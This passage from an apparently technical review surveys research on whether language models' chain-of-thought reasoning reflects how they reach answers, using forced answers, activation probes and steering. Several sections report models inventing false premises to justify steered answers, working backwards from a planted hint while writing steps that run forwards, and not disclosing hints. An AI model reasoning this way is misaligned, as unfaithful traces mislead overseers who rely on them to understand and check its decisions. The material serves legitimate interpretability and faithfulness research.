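Those who use forced answers can reply that they don't need to know whether the model has decided. Someone who wants to stop a trace early needs to know what answer they would get, which a forced answer shows. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) call this answer readiness in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* and distinguish it from the convergence of the reasoning.

The reply is right about what the measurement shows, but a good stopping rule needs more. Zhou and colleagues write the expected gain in accuracy from stopping as

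P(forced answer is correct) − P(answer after continuing is correct).

In their example, two partial traces each have a 50% chance of ending correctly. The forced answer has a 75% chance of being correct in one, so stopping helps, and a 25% chance in the other, so stopping hurts. Forced answers provide only the chance of being correct if the model stops, and estimating the chance if it continues requires continuations or some way of predicting them.

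When the forced answer is already correct, continuing seems to do little harm. Zhou and colleagues took 379 partial traces on MATH-500, each cut at the first point where the small model's forced answer was correct, and sampled four continuations from each. Of these continuations, 96.4% were correct, and all four were correct for 348 of the traces. Twelve of the original traces had gone on to a wrong answer, and only 47.9% of the new continuations from those were correct, a near-even split like the one in the invented trace. These results are compatible with the poor accuracy that Mo and colleagues found at the first agreement, because Zhou and colleagues selected their points using the correct answers, which nobody has when deciding whether to stop.

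The accuracy lost by stopping early also depends on how the model is stopped. *VERS* (2026) tested a model on 387 questions, letting it reason until four forced answers in a row agreed. Returning the agreed answer gave an accuracy of 39.5%, 13.7 points lower than letting the model continue. Ending the reasoning at the same place but letting the model write its answer freely gave 49.4%, a loss of 3.9 points. One possible reason for the smaller loss is that the model keeps reasoning while it writes its answer. *OS-Pruner* (2026) reports that several models did this when cut off very early, although GPT-OSS-20B did not. A forced answer therefore measures the result of stopping with a particular answer prefix, and another way of stopping may give higher accuracy.

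### Which claims need resampling

Some claims about forced answers hold without any resampling, because a saved trace is itself one sampled continuation from each of its own cuts. For a cut chosen without looking ahead, the share of traces that end on their forced answer estimates the average probability of doing so:

average of 1[final answer = Aₖ] ≈ average of pₖ(Aₖ).

The tool-choice result from Datta and colleagues is of this kind. On average, Qwen3-4B was very likely to end up choosing the tool it would have named at the start. Lanham and colleagues' curves also support statements about averages.

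The last switch is different because researchers identify it by looking at how the trace ended. The forced answer stays the same after it by definition, so that stability is not evidence about what other continuations would have done. Datta and colleagues' finding that about half of the tokens come after the last switch accurately describes the traces they saved, but it does not show that the models had decided by then or that the remaining tokens could not have changed the answer.

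One could test this without resampling at every sentence, by sampling perhaps 20 continuations from the last switch in each trace. If nearly all of a trace's continuations ended on the same answer, it would be reasonable to say that the outcome was fixed at that point and to call the rest of the trace post-decision tokens.

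## Answers that can be predicted before any reasoning is written

An activation probe doesn't rely on text the model writes, unlike forced answers and resampled continuations, so researchers can apply one after the model has read the question but before it writes any reasoning. In several models, a probe at that point predicts the final answer well. The model may have already chosen the answer, or the question alone may be enough to predict the answer that the reasoning will probably reach. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers alter the activations and check whether the answer changes.

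### Training and reading a probe

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, built one of the simplest kinds of probe. Their questions all have a yes or no answer, and their prompts end with "Let's think step by step:". For each model and task, they took 500 training questions, let the model reason and answer, and saved its activations at the final colon, just before the reasoning begins. They then sorted the activations by the answer that the model went on to give, and subtracted one group's average from the other's:

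w = μ(yes) − μ(no).

Like an activation, w is a long list of numbers. One can picture it as an arrow from the typical "no" activation to the typical "yes" activation. A new question with activation x gets the score

s = (x · w) / (|x| |w|),

which is the cosine of the angle between x and w. The score is higher the more closely x points in the direction of w. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for yes and (1, 1) for no. Then w would be (2, 0), and a new question with the activation (3, 4) would score 0.6.

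The probe is trained on the model's own final answers, right or wrong, so it predicts which answer the model will give. Cox and colleagues computed a separate w for each layer and report the one that did best on 500 test questions, which slightly inflates the results.

They measure success by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. If three "yes" questions score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two "no" questions score 0.4 and 0.1, the "yes" question scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A useless probe has an AUC of about 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

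### Five small models on yes/no questions

The models were Google's Gemma 2, in sizes of 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5, in sizes of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. Their developers trained them to follow instructions but not to write long reasoning traces, so they reason for a few sentences in the reply itself.

Cox and colleagues also tested how much the answers depended on that reasoning. For each model and task, they took 50 correct replies and replaced the reasoning with either an ellipsis or a version that GPT-5 had lightly edited to imply the wrong answer. The table gives the range across the five models, except for the gain in accuracy, which is an average across them.

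| Task | Example | AUC | Accuracy gained by reasoning | Answer changes without the reasoning | Answer changes with false reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | Is an iPhone at Iwo Jima an anachronism? | 0.99–1.00 | 1.2 points | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social chemistry | Is keeping things clean appropriate? | 0.99–1.00 | −0.2 points | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports understanding | Could Kylian Mbappe have gone in "studs up"? | 0.81–0.96 | 9.4 points | 10–52% | 16–54% |
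| Logical deduction | Given these clues, is the black book leftmost? | 0.69–0.88 | 9.7 points | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The AUC is above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task, but never on logical deduction. Cox and colleagues attribute this exception to reasoning being useful on logic questions, where the models work out the answer as they write, making it harder to predict beforehand.

The numbers support this only loosely. Reasoning helps almost as much on the sports questions, where the probes do much better. Within logical deduction, the relationship reverses. Gemma 2 9B gains 24 points from reasoning and has the most predictable answers, with an AUC of 0.88, while Gemma 2 2B gains nothing and has the least predictable ones, at 0.69. Perhaps the smaller model's answers to logic questions are partly random, which would limit how well any probe could predict them.

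The last two columns show that a predictable answer can still depend on the reasoning. The probes predicted answers about anachronisms nearly perfectly, yet false reasoning changed more than half of the answers in every model. If the models had settled on those answers beforehand, they often changed them when the reasoning supported a different answer.

A model may not need its reasoning even when a probe predicts its answers poorly. On logical deduction, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 3B kept all 50 of their correct answers when an ellipsis replaced the reasoning, although the probes' AUCs were only about 0.7. The models may have computed the answer in the few tokens after the colon, or held it in a form that a single direction cannot capture.

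### Adding a direction to the activations

A probe can succeed on information that the model never uses. Steering tests this by adding a multiple of w to the activations while the model writes. At each token t after the prompt, Cox and colleagues replaced the activation xₜ in the chosen layer with

xₜ + αw.

A positive α pushes towards yes and a negative α towards no, and the push is stronger the further α is from zero. In the two-number example, α = −1 changes (3, 4) to (1, 4) and lowers the score from 0.6 to 0.24.

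The researchers steered models away from their correct answers, raising α in steps up to 20. As a control, they added a random vector orthogonal to w and of the same length, using a new one for each question.

Steering along w changed the answer in over 50% of cases, and it changed more answers than the random directions did for every model and task. The comparison is better evidence than the 50% figure, because the random directions also changed answers, with an effect that levelled off near 50%. Cox and colleagues point out that a strong enough push in any direction may leave a model guessing, and guesses on balanced yes/no questions are wrong half the time. The gap between w and the random directions was widest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, where random directions changed fewer answers than in the smaller models. Strong steering also left many replies without a readable answer, so the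 range of useful strengths was often narrow.

### Invented premises and conclusions that do not follow

When steering produced a wrong answer, Cox and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to check whether any premise in the reasoning was false and whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

One of the paper's examples, the sentence "Lionel Messi shot a free throw", can illustrate the two patterns the researchers expected. The sentence is implausible because Messi plays soccer and free throws belong to basketball. A model steered towards "plausible" might write that Messi is a basketball player, inventing a premise that supports the wrong answer. The paper calls this confabulation. The model might instead state both facts correctly and still call the sentence plausible, which the paper calls non-entailment.

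Both patterns occurred. In a question about a golf tournament, Mel finished above Ada. Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote that this put Ada above Mel and concluded that Ada could have come first. In another question, the same model correctly worked out that a sports car was older than the other two vehicles, but then agreed that it was the newest.

Most often, the reasoning had both flaws. Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label a random sample of 200 cases a second time to check its consistency. In the first round, 108 cases had an invented false premise and a conclusion that did not follow, 47 had only the false premise, and 40 had only the faulty conclusion. The combination became more common as steering grew stronger, which suggests that many of the flips came from general damage to the model. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, an earlier blog post on Gemma 2 9B, found a cleaner split. Of 69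 replies to sports questions, 34 had a conclusion that did not follow and 31 had an invented premise.

When a steered model invents a premise, it may be rationalising deliberately, or steering may have changed what it treats as fact. In the second case, a model that now represents Messi as a basketball player could reason faithfully from that error. The blog post considers the second explanation unlikely, because making an implausible sentence plausible takes false premises that fit together. In one case, Gemma wrote that De'Aaron Fox is a basketball player and that bicycle kicks are common in basketball. It matched premises in this way for many sports.

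That argument would be stronger if the steering had stopped before the model wrote its premises. If w represents something like "these things belong together", adding it at every token could lead the model to name a matching sport each time, without any plan for the conclusion.

The pattern extends beyond these two model families. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* reports that models from three families have a direction that reflects how correct the model considers each option. The direction can be read at the end of each option, before the model has written anything. Steering the models with it made them invent reasoning for an option the researchers had chosen. This kind of reasoning was less common on questions that call for step-by-step maths.

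### Deciding whether to call a tool

Cox and colleagues mainly studied models without reasoning traces. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments on two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They studied whether the models called a tool (outside software such as a weather service) or replied without one. They used the benchmarks When2Call and BFCL, which mix requests that a tool can handle with requests that it can't.

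Their probe is a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each number in the activation and turns the weighted sum into a probability. Before the first token of the trace, its AUC was above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. This fits Datta and colleagues' finding that when Qwen3-4B is forced to pick a tool before reasoning, it nearly always picks the one it ends up choosing after reasoning.

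About 5% of the way into the trace, the AUC dropped, then climbed to almost 1 by the end. The probe's prediction before the trace matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time. The dip may mean that early reasoning reopens the choice, or only that the choice is harder to read while the model is restating the request.

To steer the model, Esakkiraja and colleagues also used the difference between two averages, which they added both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote. They tested 100 requests in each direction. The table shows how often the choice flipped at the strongest setting, and includes Qwen3-4B with its reasoning switched off.

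| Model and benchmark | Call removed, with reasoning | Call removed, no reasoning | Call added, with reasoning | Call added, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 18% | 62% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 20% | 53% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | – | 21% | – |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | – | 79% | – |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 7% to 79%. The lowest rate was 11% at the strongest setting and 2% with weaker steering. As a control, the researchers steered at a similar strength with a direction from an unrelated true/false task, and no choices flipped. This control is more demanding than a random direction because the unrelated direction represents something in the model.

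In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model replies that it can't play the song. When steered towards calling a tool, it generates reasoning that the tool only adjusts the volume but the user might want that anyway, then sets the volume to 100. In another example, a user wants a unisex salon in Pleasanton, and a suitable search tool is available. When steered away from calling a tool, the model generates reasoning about whether the city name needs a state after it, then replies with a request for more details.

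Two other language models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted the traces into six categories. They agreed on the category for 161 of the traces where steering had added a call. In 108 of these, the steered model invented facts, settings or user wishes to support the call, and in 48 it mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds.

When steering had removed a call, the model invented support in only 4 of the 88 traces on which the judges agreed. In 61, it hedged at length or wavered between the two choices. So the claim that the model rationalises a flipped choice in its trace holds mainly for added calls. The task may explain part of that, because a model that calls a tool without the necessary information has to make something up.

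Steering often failed to change the choice but still lengthened the trace. When asked for the weather in Quintana Roo, a Mexican state, Qwen3-4B wrote more than three times as much under steering, mostly about whether the tool accepted states. It then made the same call as without steering.

### Working backwards from a hint

In the steering experiments, researchers impose an answer from inside the model. A user can do something similar by suggesting an answer in the question. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from their employer, Anthropic. They used circuit tracing, which maps how features inside a model influence one another and the output.

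*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, an Anthropic blog post, describes a test in which researchers gave a model a hard maths problem with an incorrect hint about the answer. According to the post, the model settled on the number that the calculation should reach and then found steps that led there. For example, suppose the hint is 12 and the last step of the problem doubles some quantity. The model halves 12 to get 6, then writes that the quantity is 6 and doubles it to get 12, so the 6 came from the hint even though the written steps run forwards.

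This is more direct evidence of reasoning towards a known answer than a successful probe, because the researchers traced the path from the hint to the intermediate step. But the prompt supplied the answer, so the case doesn't show that a model has its own answer before it reasons. One example also doesn't show how often models reason towards an answer they were given.

Someone without access to the model's internals can check only whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a blog post on newer models, found that when Claude models followed a hint, they disclosed it more often if it was wrong than if it was right. For the newest Claude models, the test had to rely on a summary of the reasoning.

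### What the state before reasoning contributes

A probe can predict an answer that the model has not yet worked out. Suppose a model is asked questions such as whether 4,817 × 3,209 is more than 10 million. A probe that detects only the size of the first number would predict the model's answers better than chance, even if the activations did not encode the product.

Gemma 2 9B may be a real case. On logical deduction it was right 65% of the time without reasoning and 90% of the time with it, so its two sets of answers can agree on at most 76% of the questions. The probe's AUC for the answer after reasoning was 0.88. Agreement and AUC are on different scales, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the activations may predict the answer after reasoning better than the model's immediate answer does.

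On the tool-calling benchmarks, a probe could also succeed by picking up on differences between the requests, without detecting any choice by the model. Some When2Call requests come with no tools at all, and BFCL's unsuitable requests come from a different collection than its suitable ones.

Cox and colleagues think their probes are more likely to find general concepts that determine the answer in context, such as implausibility, than a feature meaning "my answer is yes". When they converted the probe directions into words, many results were meaningless, but those for anachronisms included "impossible". Recognising implausibility is nearly the same as answering a question about whether a sentence is plausible. No comparable concept gives a model the solution to an equation, so success on yes/no questions may not carry over to maths.

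Steering shows that a direction affects the answer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the model's state before reasoning. Cox and colleagues added w at every token after the final colon. This left the activation their probe reads unchanged, but it altered the one just before the model wrote its answer. They treat conclusions that don't follow from the written reasoning as evidence that the answer bypasses it. But steering towards "yes" just as the model answers could produce such conclusions even if the model had no answer beforehand.

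Esakkiraja and colleagues steered both the prompt and the whole reasoning trace. At the strongest setting, Qwen3-4B flipped its choice more often with reasoning than without it in every comparison. If steering worked only by replacing a choice the model made before reasoning, removing the reasoning should make little difference. The extra flips probably come from what the steered model writes, or from steering hundreds of additional tokens.

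A closer test would alter the activations at the end of the prompt, then let the model reason without further intervention. If its answers still flipped, the state before reasoning would have a clear causal role. Even that result would need careful interpretation, because Kang, Musker and colleagues argue in *Schrödinger's CoT* that measuring the causal effect of written reasoning can change the effect.

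The results were also weaker in the one reasoning model Cox and colleagues tried, GPT-OSS-20B. Its AUC stayed above 0.9 on anachronisms but was considerably lower on the other three tasks. Steering changed barely more answers than random directions did, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models depend more on what they write because their training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers.

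The steering result may partly reflect the method. GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiments because they thought this design needed a different technique. The steering method can't explain the lower AUCs, which involve no steering. But probes that Esakkiraja and colleagues trained on the same model accurately predicted its tool calls before its trace began, so how much an activation reveals at that point seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

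## When the answer settles during reasoning, and what shifts that point

A probe applied before a model starts reasoning shows only the model's starting point. To follow an answer through the reasoning trace, Boppana and colleagues compared three ways of predicting it at each point. They tested DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B on four-option multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Redux. MMLU-Redux is a corrected question set covering 57 subjects, and most of its questions require recall more than multi-step reasoning.

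The three methods use different information about the same partial trace:

- An activation probe reads the model's activations up to that point and gives a probability for each option.
- The model gives a forced answer, again with a probability for each option.
- A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the text so far and names the option that the first model seems likely to choose, or replies "N/A" if the text gives no clear sign.

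The second model, called the reader below, has access only to the text, like a person reading the trace. If the probe predicts the final answer long before the reader can, the activations contain information about the answer that is not yet in the text.

### A probe that can look back

Cox and colleagues used a probe that reads a single token, the colon before the reasoning begins. A probe of this kind fails inside a long trace. On R1's MMLU traces, a linear probe that read one token's activation predicted the final answer 32% of the time, averaged over all positions, compared with about 28% for guessing. An attention probe on the same layer reached 88%.

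The colon always comes just before the model starts to reason, so information about the answer can collect there. In the middle of a trace, the current token might be "the" or a bracket, and its activation may not contain the answer. The model can still produce the answer because its attention layers retrieve information from earlier tokens.

An attention probe has a simple version of the same ability. It gives each token so far a weight, averages the activations according to those weights, and makes its prediction from the result. Scalena and colleagues, who use a similar probe, make the weight of token j proportional to

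exp(q · xⱼ),

where xⱼ is the token's activation and q is a list of numbers that the probe learns. If q · x is 0 for two tokens and 3 for another, the weights are 4.5%, 4.5% and 91%. The prediction then depends almost entirely on one token, wherever it stands in the trace.

Boppana and colleagues also trained an attention probe on random labels, and it scored 28%. They take this as evidence that their real probe reads out an answer rather than working one out. The control is weaker than it sounds, because even a powerful probe could not learn to answer new questions from random labels.

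### The performativity rate

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer predicted the final answer well from the start of the trace, while the reader could only do so later. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved together. Even there, R1's probe and forced answer did better than random guessing at the start. They were both wrong on the same question about 40% of the time, whereas two independent random guesses would both be wrong 56% of the time.

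To turn this contrast into a number, Boppana and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the course of the trace. They then took the difference between the slopes of two curves in every 5% of the trace and averaged it. They call the result the performativity rate:

rate = |average slope of the probe's accuracy − average slope of the reader's accuracy|.

They also calculated it with forced answers in place of the probe.

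| Model and questions | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A curve's average slope over a whole trace equals its total rise, so the rate is roughly how much more the reader's accuracy rises than the probe's. If the probe's accuracy goes from 0.80 to 0.95 and the reader's from 0.25 to 0.95, the rises are 0.15 and 0.70, and the rate is 0.55. On this interpretation, the accuracy of the reader of R1's text rose about 42 percentage points more than that of the probe on its activations over an MMLU trace, and about one point more over a GPQA trace.

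A rate near zero therefore means that the two curves rise in parallel, possibly with a wide gap between them. If the probe went from 0.60 to 0.90 and the reader from 0.20 to 0.50, the rate would be zero even though the reader stayed 40 points behind the probe throughout. The curves for R1 on GPQA Diamond start close together, so there was no such gap in that case, but the rate alone could not show this.

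The reader is also instructed not to solve the question and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. The probe must always pick an option, and it can use anything in the activations, including information from the question. On R1's MMLU traces, it beat chance while the model was still processing the question. Some of the gap on MMLU may therefore arise only because the answers to easy questions are predictable, as they were in the experiments on yes/no questions. One could measure how much by letting a second reader use the question as well as the trace.

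The probe is also at a disadvantage on GPQA Diamond, since Boppana and colleagues trained it only on MMLU. Its average accuracy on GPQA was 68% for R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS-120B. But further training on about 20 GPQA questions made almost no difference, and the forced answers, which need no training, show the same contrast between MMLU and GPQA.

### Larger models settle earlier on the same questions

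Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU comparison on four smaller models, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen models on R1's output. Averaged over the trace, the best probe's accuracy rose with size:

| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion | 671 billion (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 55% | 64% | 72% | 73% | 88% |

For the smallest model, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. The smaller models' text also lagged less behind their activations, especially in the first half. Boppana and colleagues suggest that a small model knows fewer of the answers and has to work more of them out. R1 may be able to recall the answer to an MMLU question that a model with 1.5 billion parameters has to reason through.

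The models in this comparison differ in more than size. The four smaller models were trained on R1's traces, while R1 itself was trained with reinforcement learning. The probes were also less reliable on some of the smaller models. Probes failed at most layers of the 14-billion-parameter model, so low accuracy could reflect poor probe training as well as an unsettled answer. Boppana and colleagues left GPQA Diamond out of this comparison because it was too hard for the smaller models.

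In these smaller models, forced answers were a worse guide to the final answer than the probe. In the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the accuracy of forced answers even fell in the second half of the trace, possibly because a model cut off mid-calculation answers from that calculation, while the probe, trained to predict the final answer, does not.

### Backtracking and sudden realisations

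Traces often contain a "Wait" or an "Oh, I see now". If a model wrote these while already sure of its answer, they would be strong evidence that the reasoning is for show. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini label every step at which the model backtracked, had a realisation or reconsidered something. They then separated out the traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. On MMLU, 215 of R1's 522 traces met this condition.

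Such steps were about half as common in the confident traces. For R1, they made up 2.0% of steps in the confident traces and 4.5% in the others. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%. According to the paper's abstract, these turning points occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts of belief, but the counts don't support a claim that strong. If R1's traces were equally long in both groups, nearly a quarter of the turning points would fall in the confident ones. The other group could also include traces without large shifts, such as one whose confidence stayed at 80% throughout.

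Boppana and colleagues also tested, step by step, whether turning points coincide with changes in the probe. They counted a shift when the probability of the leading answer changed by 20 points between two steps, then looked for turning points in the next ten steps. R1 reconsidered about twice as often after a shift as at other times on MMLU, but not on GPQA Diamond. GPT-OSS-120B's results also differed between the two sets, and changing the threshold or the window altered the results substantially. The evidence therefore links backtracking to uncertain traces, but not to particular moments of uncertainty within them.

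Two of R1's traces show the extremes. The first is for a question about what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe's confidence in the final answer was over 90% before the reasoning began, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The second is for a question about what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe's confidence in option B, which would be right in Python 2, climbed to 90% as the model went through the options, so stopping there would have given the wrong answer. At step 38 the model took the difference between the two versions into account and changed its answer, and the probe's prediction changed with it.

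### The largest jump in confidence

Scalena and colleagues look for a single turning point by following the model's confidence in its forced answer from sentence to sentence. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B on MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Let Xᵢ be the question and the first i sentences of the trace, followed by the end-of-thinking token and an answer prefix. The confidence at step i is the probability of the most likely next token:

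pᵢ = max P(a | Xᵢ), taken over all tokens a.

The change at each step is Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁, and the commitment boundary i\* is the step where Δᵢ is largest. In the clock example, the change at the boundary is 4.5 times the next largest.

Scalena and colleagues conclude that the final answer usually emerges abruptly. Across 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump in confidence was a median of 4.6 times the second largest (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 4.9). They report this ratio only for gpt-oss-20b. On MATH-500, most of the model's confidence values were also close to either the level without reasoning or the level with the full trace.

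The boundary's position varied widely between models. Gemma reached it after 13% to 23% of the tokens in the trace, depending on the dataset, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. When Scalena and colleagues changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's trace, changes after the boundary affected its answers much less than changes before it.

The formula covers only the first token of an answer, so if 49 and 420 both begin with the token "4", high confidence in "4" could belong to either number. The researchers had to discard traces with such collisions. About 9% of traces had one, but for Gemma on AIME 2025, 57% of the 90 traces did, which left only 39 for that result.

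The paper also describes its confidence measure in two ways. The main formula uses the most likely token, whichever answer it belongs to, while an appendix uses the first token of the answer the model gives after the full trace. With the main formula, but not the appendix's version, the boundary could fall at a jump in confidence in an answer the model later abandons.

### Mid-guesses

Before the boundary, a model may be confident in an answer that it later abandons. Scalena and colleagues call this a mid-guess. To distinguish it from an answer the model gives only because someone forces it to, they set a threshold halfway between the confidence without reasoning and the confidence after the full trace:

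τ = p₀ + ½(pₙ − p₀).

A forced answer with confidence below the threshold τ counts as no guess. An answer above τ is a final guess if it matches the full trace's answer and a mid-guess if it does not. In the clock example, τ is 0.50 + ½(0.99 − 0.50), or about 0.75. The model's confidence in its early answer, D, never exceeds 0.51, so D is not a mid-guess. D would have been one if the confidence had reached 0.80 at step 2.

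Many of gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces went straight from no guess to the final guess, and these averaged 306 tokens. Traces that passed through one or more mid-guesses averaged 688 tokens, and the mid-guesses had an average confidence of 0.69. Trace length rose with the number of mid-guesses on three of the four datasets, but there was no significant relationship on AIME 2025. Logic puzzles produced many more mid-guesses than the other questions, even under a stricter threshold.

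Separate traces on the same question tended to share mid-guesses. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the median overlap between two traces was 0.71, meaning that about seven in ten of the distinct mid-guesses in the pair appeared in both. Scalena and colleagues treat mid-guesses as hypotheses that the model holds and then revises. The overlap fits that account, but it could also arise because two attempts at the same problem often calculate the same intermediate quantities. Mo and colleagues found that many early forced answers are intermediate quantities from an unfinished calculation.

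### Which traces the boundary describes

Every trace has a commitment boundary, because the boundary is defined as the step with the largest change in confidence. If confidence rose from 0.20 to 0.95 in a hundred almost equal steps, the definition would still select whichever step was slightly larger than the rest. The ratio of 4.6 makes the boundary informative for gpt-oss-20b. Without the corresponding ratios for Gemma, it is harder to tell whether the early boundaries in its traces are equally sharp.

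Scalena and colleagues also kept only traces in which reasoning helped, dropping any trace where the model answered correctly without reasoning or where its confidence in the correct answer rose by less than 0.5 over the full trace. Applied as written, these rules remove every trace in which the forced answer never changes. If that answer is right, the model was already correct without reasoning, so the first rule excludes the trace. If it is wrong, the correct answer is never the most likely one, so its probability stays below 0.5 and cannot rise enough to pass the second rule.

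The boundary at 13% to 23% for Gemma describes only questions that the model could not answer at first but could answer after reasoning. This affects any comparison with Datta and colleagues, who found that the smoothed forced answer never changed in two-thirds of Qwen3-4B's multiple-choice traces, because none of those traces would count here. The boundary gives no estimate for questions that the model answered correctly from the start, where even more of the trace might be unnecessary.

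### Difficulty or model family

Boppana and colleagues conclude that task difficulty largely determines how performative a trace is, while Scalena and colleagues conclude that model family affects the position of the boundary more than difficulty does. Both could be right, because the two papers measure different things. Boppana and colleagues calculate the performativity rate by comparing the activations with the text, whereas Scalena and colleagues locate the boundary from forced answers alone.

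The filter in the second paper also makes any effect of difficulty harder to detect. It removes questions that a model can answer without reasoning, which are the easiest ones, where Boppana and colleagues found the most performative traces. Because those questions differ between models, the paper compares the models on different sets of questions. And with only one model from each family, the comparison can't separate the effect of family from that of size, training or reasoning effort. Effort alone can matter a good deal, as it did for GPT-OSS-20B on numeric problems.

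MATH-500 allows a fairer test because its problems are labeled by difficulty, from Level 1 to Level 5. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran four models on 150 of these problems, three times each, and looked for the first step at which the forced answer was correct. It used only traces that ended correctly. The table gives that step's average position, first as a share of all steps and then as a number of steps.

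| Model | Level 1, share | Level 5, share | Level 1, steps | Level 5, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.5% | 41.1% | 1.6 | 19.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 5.3% | 15.3% | 1.1 | 16.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 26.9% | 53.9% | 4.5 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 6.1% | 17.4% | 1.0 | 30.5 |

The choice of model affects where the answer settles more than problem difficulty does, if that point is measured as a share of the trace. Going from Level 1 to Level 5 moves the point by 10 to 27 percentage points, while the gap between the models that settle earliest and latest is 23 points at Level 1 and 39 at Level 5. Difficulty has a much larger effect than the model if the point is measured in steps. Every model takes at least seven times as many steps to settle at Level 5 as at Level 1, while the slowest model at Level 5 takes only about twice as many as the fastest.

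The two halves of the table differ because a share also depends on how much the model writes after the answer is available. At Level 5, Qwen3-30B-Thinking and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B need a similar number of steps to reach the answer, but Qwen3 then writes far more, so its answer appears to settle much earlier when measured as a share of the reasoning. Difficulty seems to mainly affect how much reasoning a model needs to reach the answer, while the amount it adds afterwards seems to depend mainly on the model. That would explain part of the disagreement, since Scalena and colleagues report the boundary as a share.

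These numbers mark when a correct answer first appears, and the model may later change it. The search also starts after the first step, so a correct answer at step 1 could mean either that the first step helped or that the question needed no reasoning. The median first correct answer on MATH-500 came at step 1 for both QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-Thinking, which suggests that many of the problems needed no reasoning.

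In *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) used the same benchmark but sampled continuations instead of forcing answers. They sampled eight at every tenth of a trace and looked for the first point where at least six were correct (seven with thinking switched off). From Level 1 to Level 5, this point moved from 13% to 32% of the trace for Qwen3-32B with thinking, from 22% to 48% for GPT-OSS-120B, and from 31% to 63% for Qwen3-8B without thinking. Here difficulty and model had effects of similar size, with shifts of 19 to 32 percentage points between levels and gaps of 18 to 31 percentage points between models.

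Their results also show that the share of text before the answer settles can mislead, even within one model. Qwen3-8B settled on its answer after 27% of the text on average with thinking on, and after 48% with thinking off. The average lengths were 2,881 and 696 tokens, so it settled after very roughly 780 and 330 tokens. With thinking on, the model therefore settled earlier as a share of the text but took more than twice as many tokens to do so. The difference in shares remained on problems that the model solved in both modes, so it isn't due to a different set of problems.

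Comparing whole benchmarks can also mislead. Wang and Zhu describe GPQA Diamond as harder than MATH-500 and say that answers settle later on it. This holds in their results for GPT-OSS-120B and for both Qwen3 models with thinking on, but with thinking off, both Qwen3 models settled earlier on GPQA. The two benchmarks differ in subject and answer format as well as difficulty, and so do MMLU and GPQA Diamond, which Boppana and colleagues compared to reach their conclusion.

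"Difficulty" could also mean difficulty for a particular model, which *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) defines by the model's own accuracy. Jia and Mu altered one step in a correct solution, had the model continue from there, and counted how often it reached a wrong answer. This measures how much the answer depends on the text, not when the answer settles. The table gives the share of wrong answers on grade-school maths (GSM8K), MMLU and hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard).

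| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

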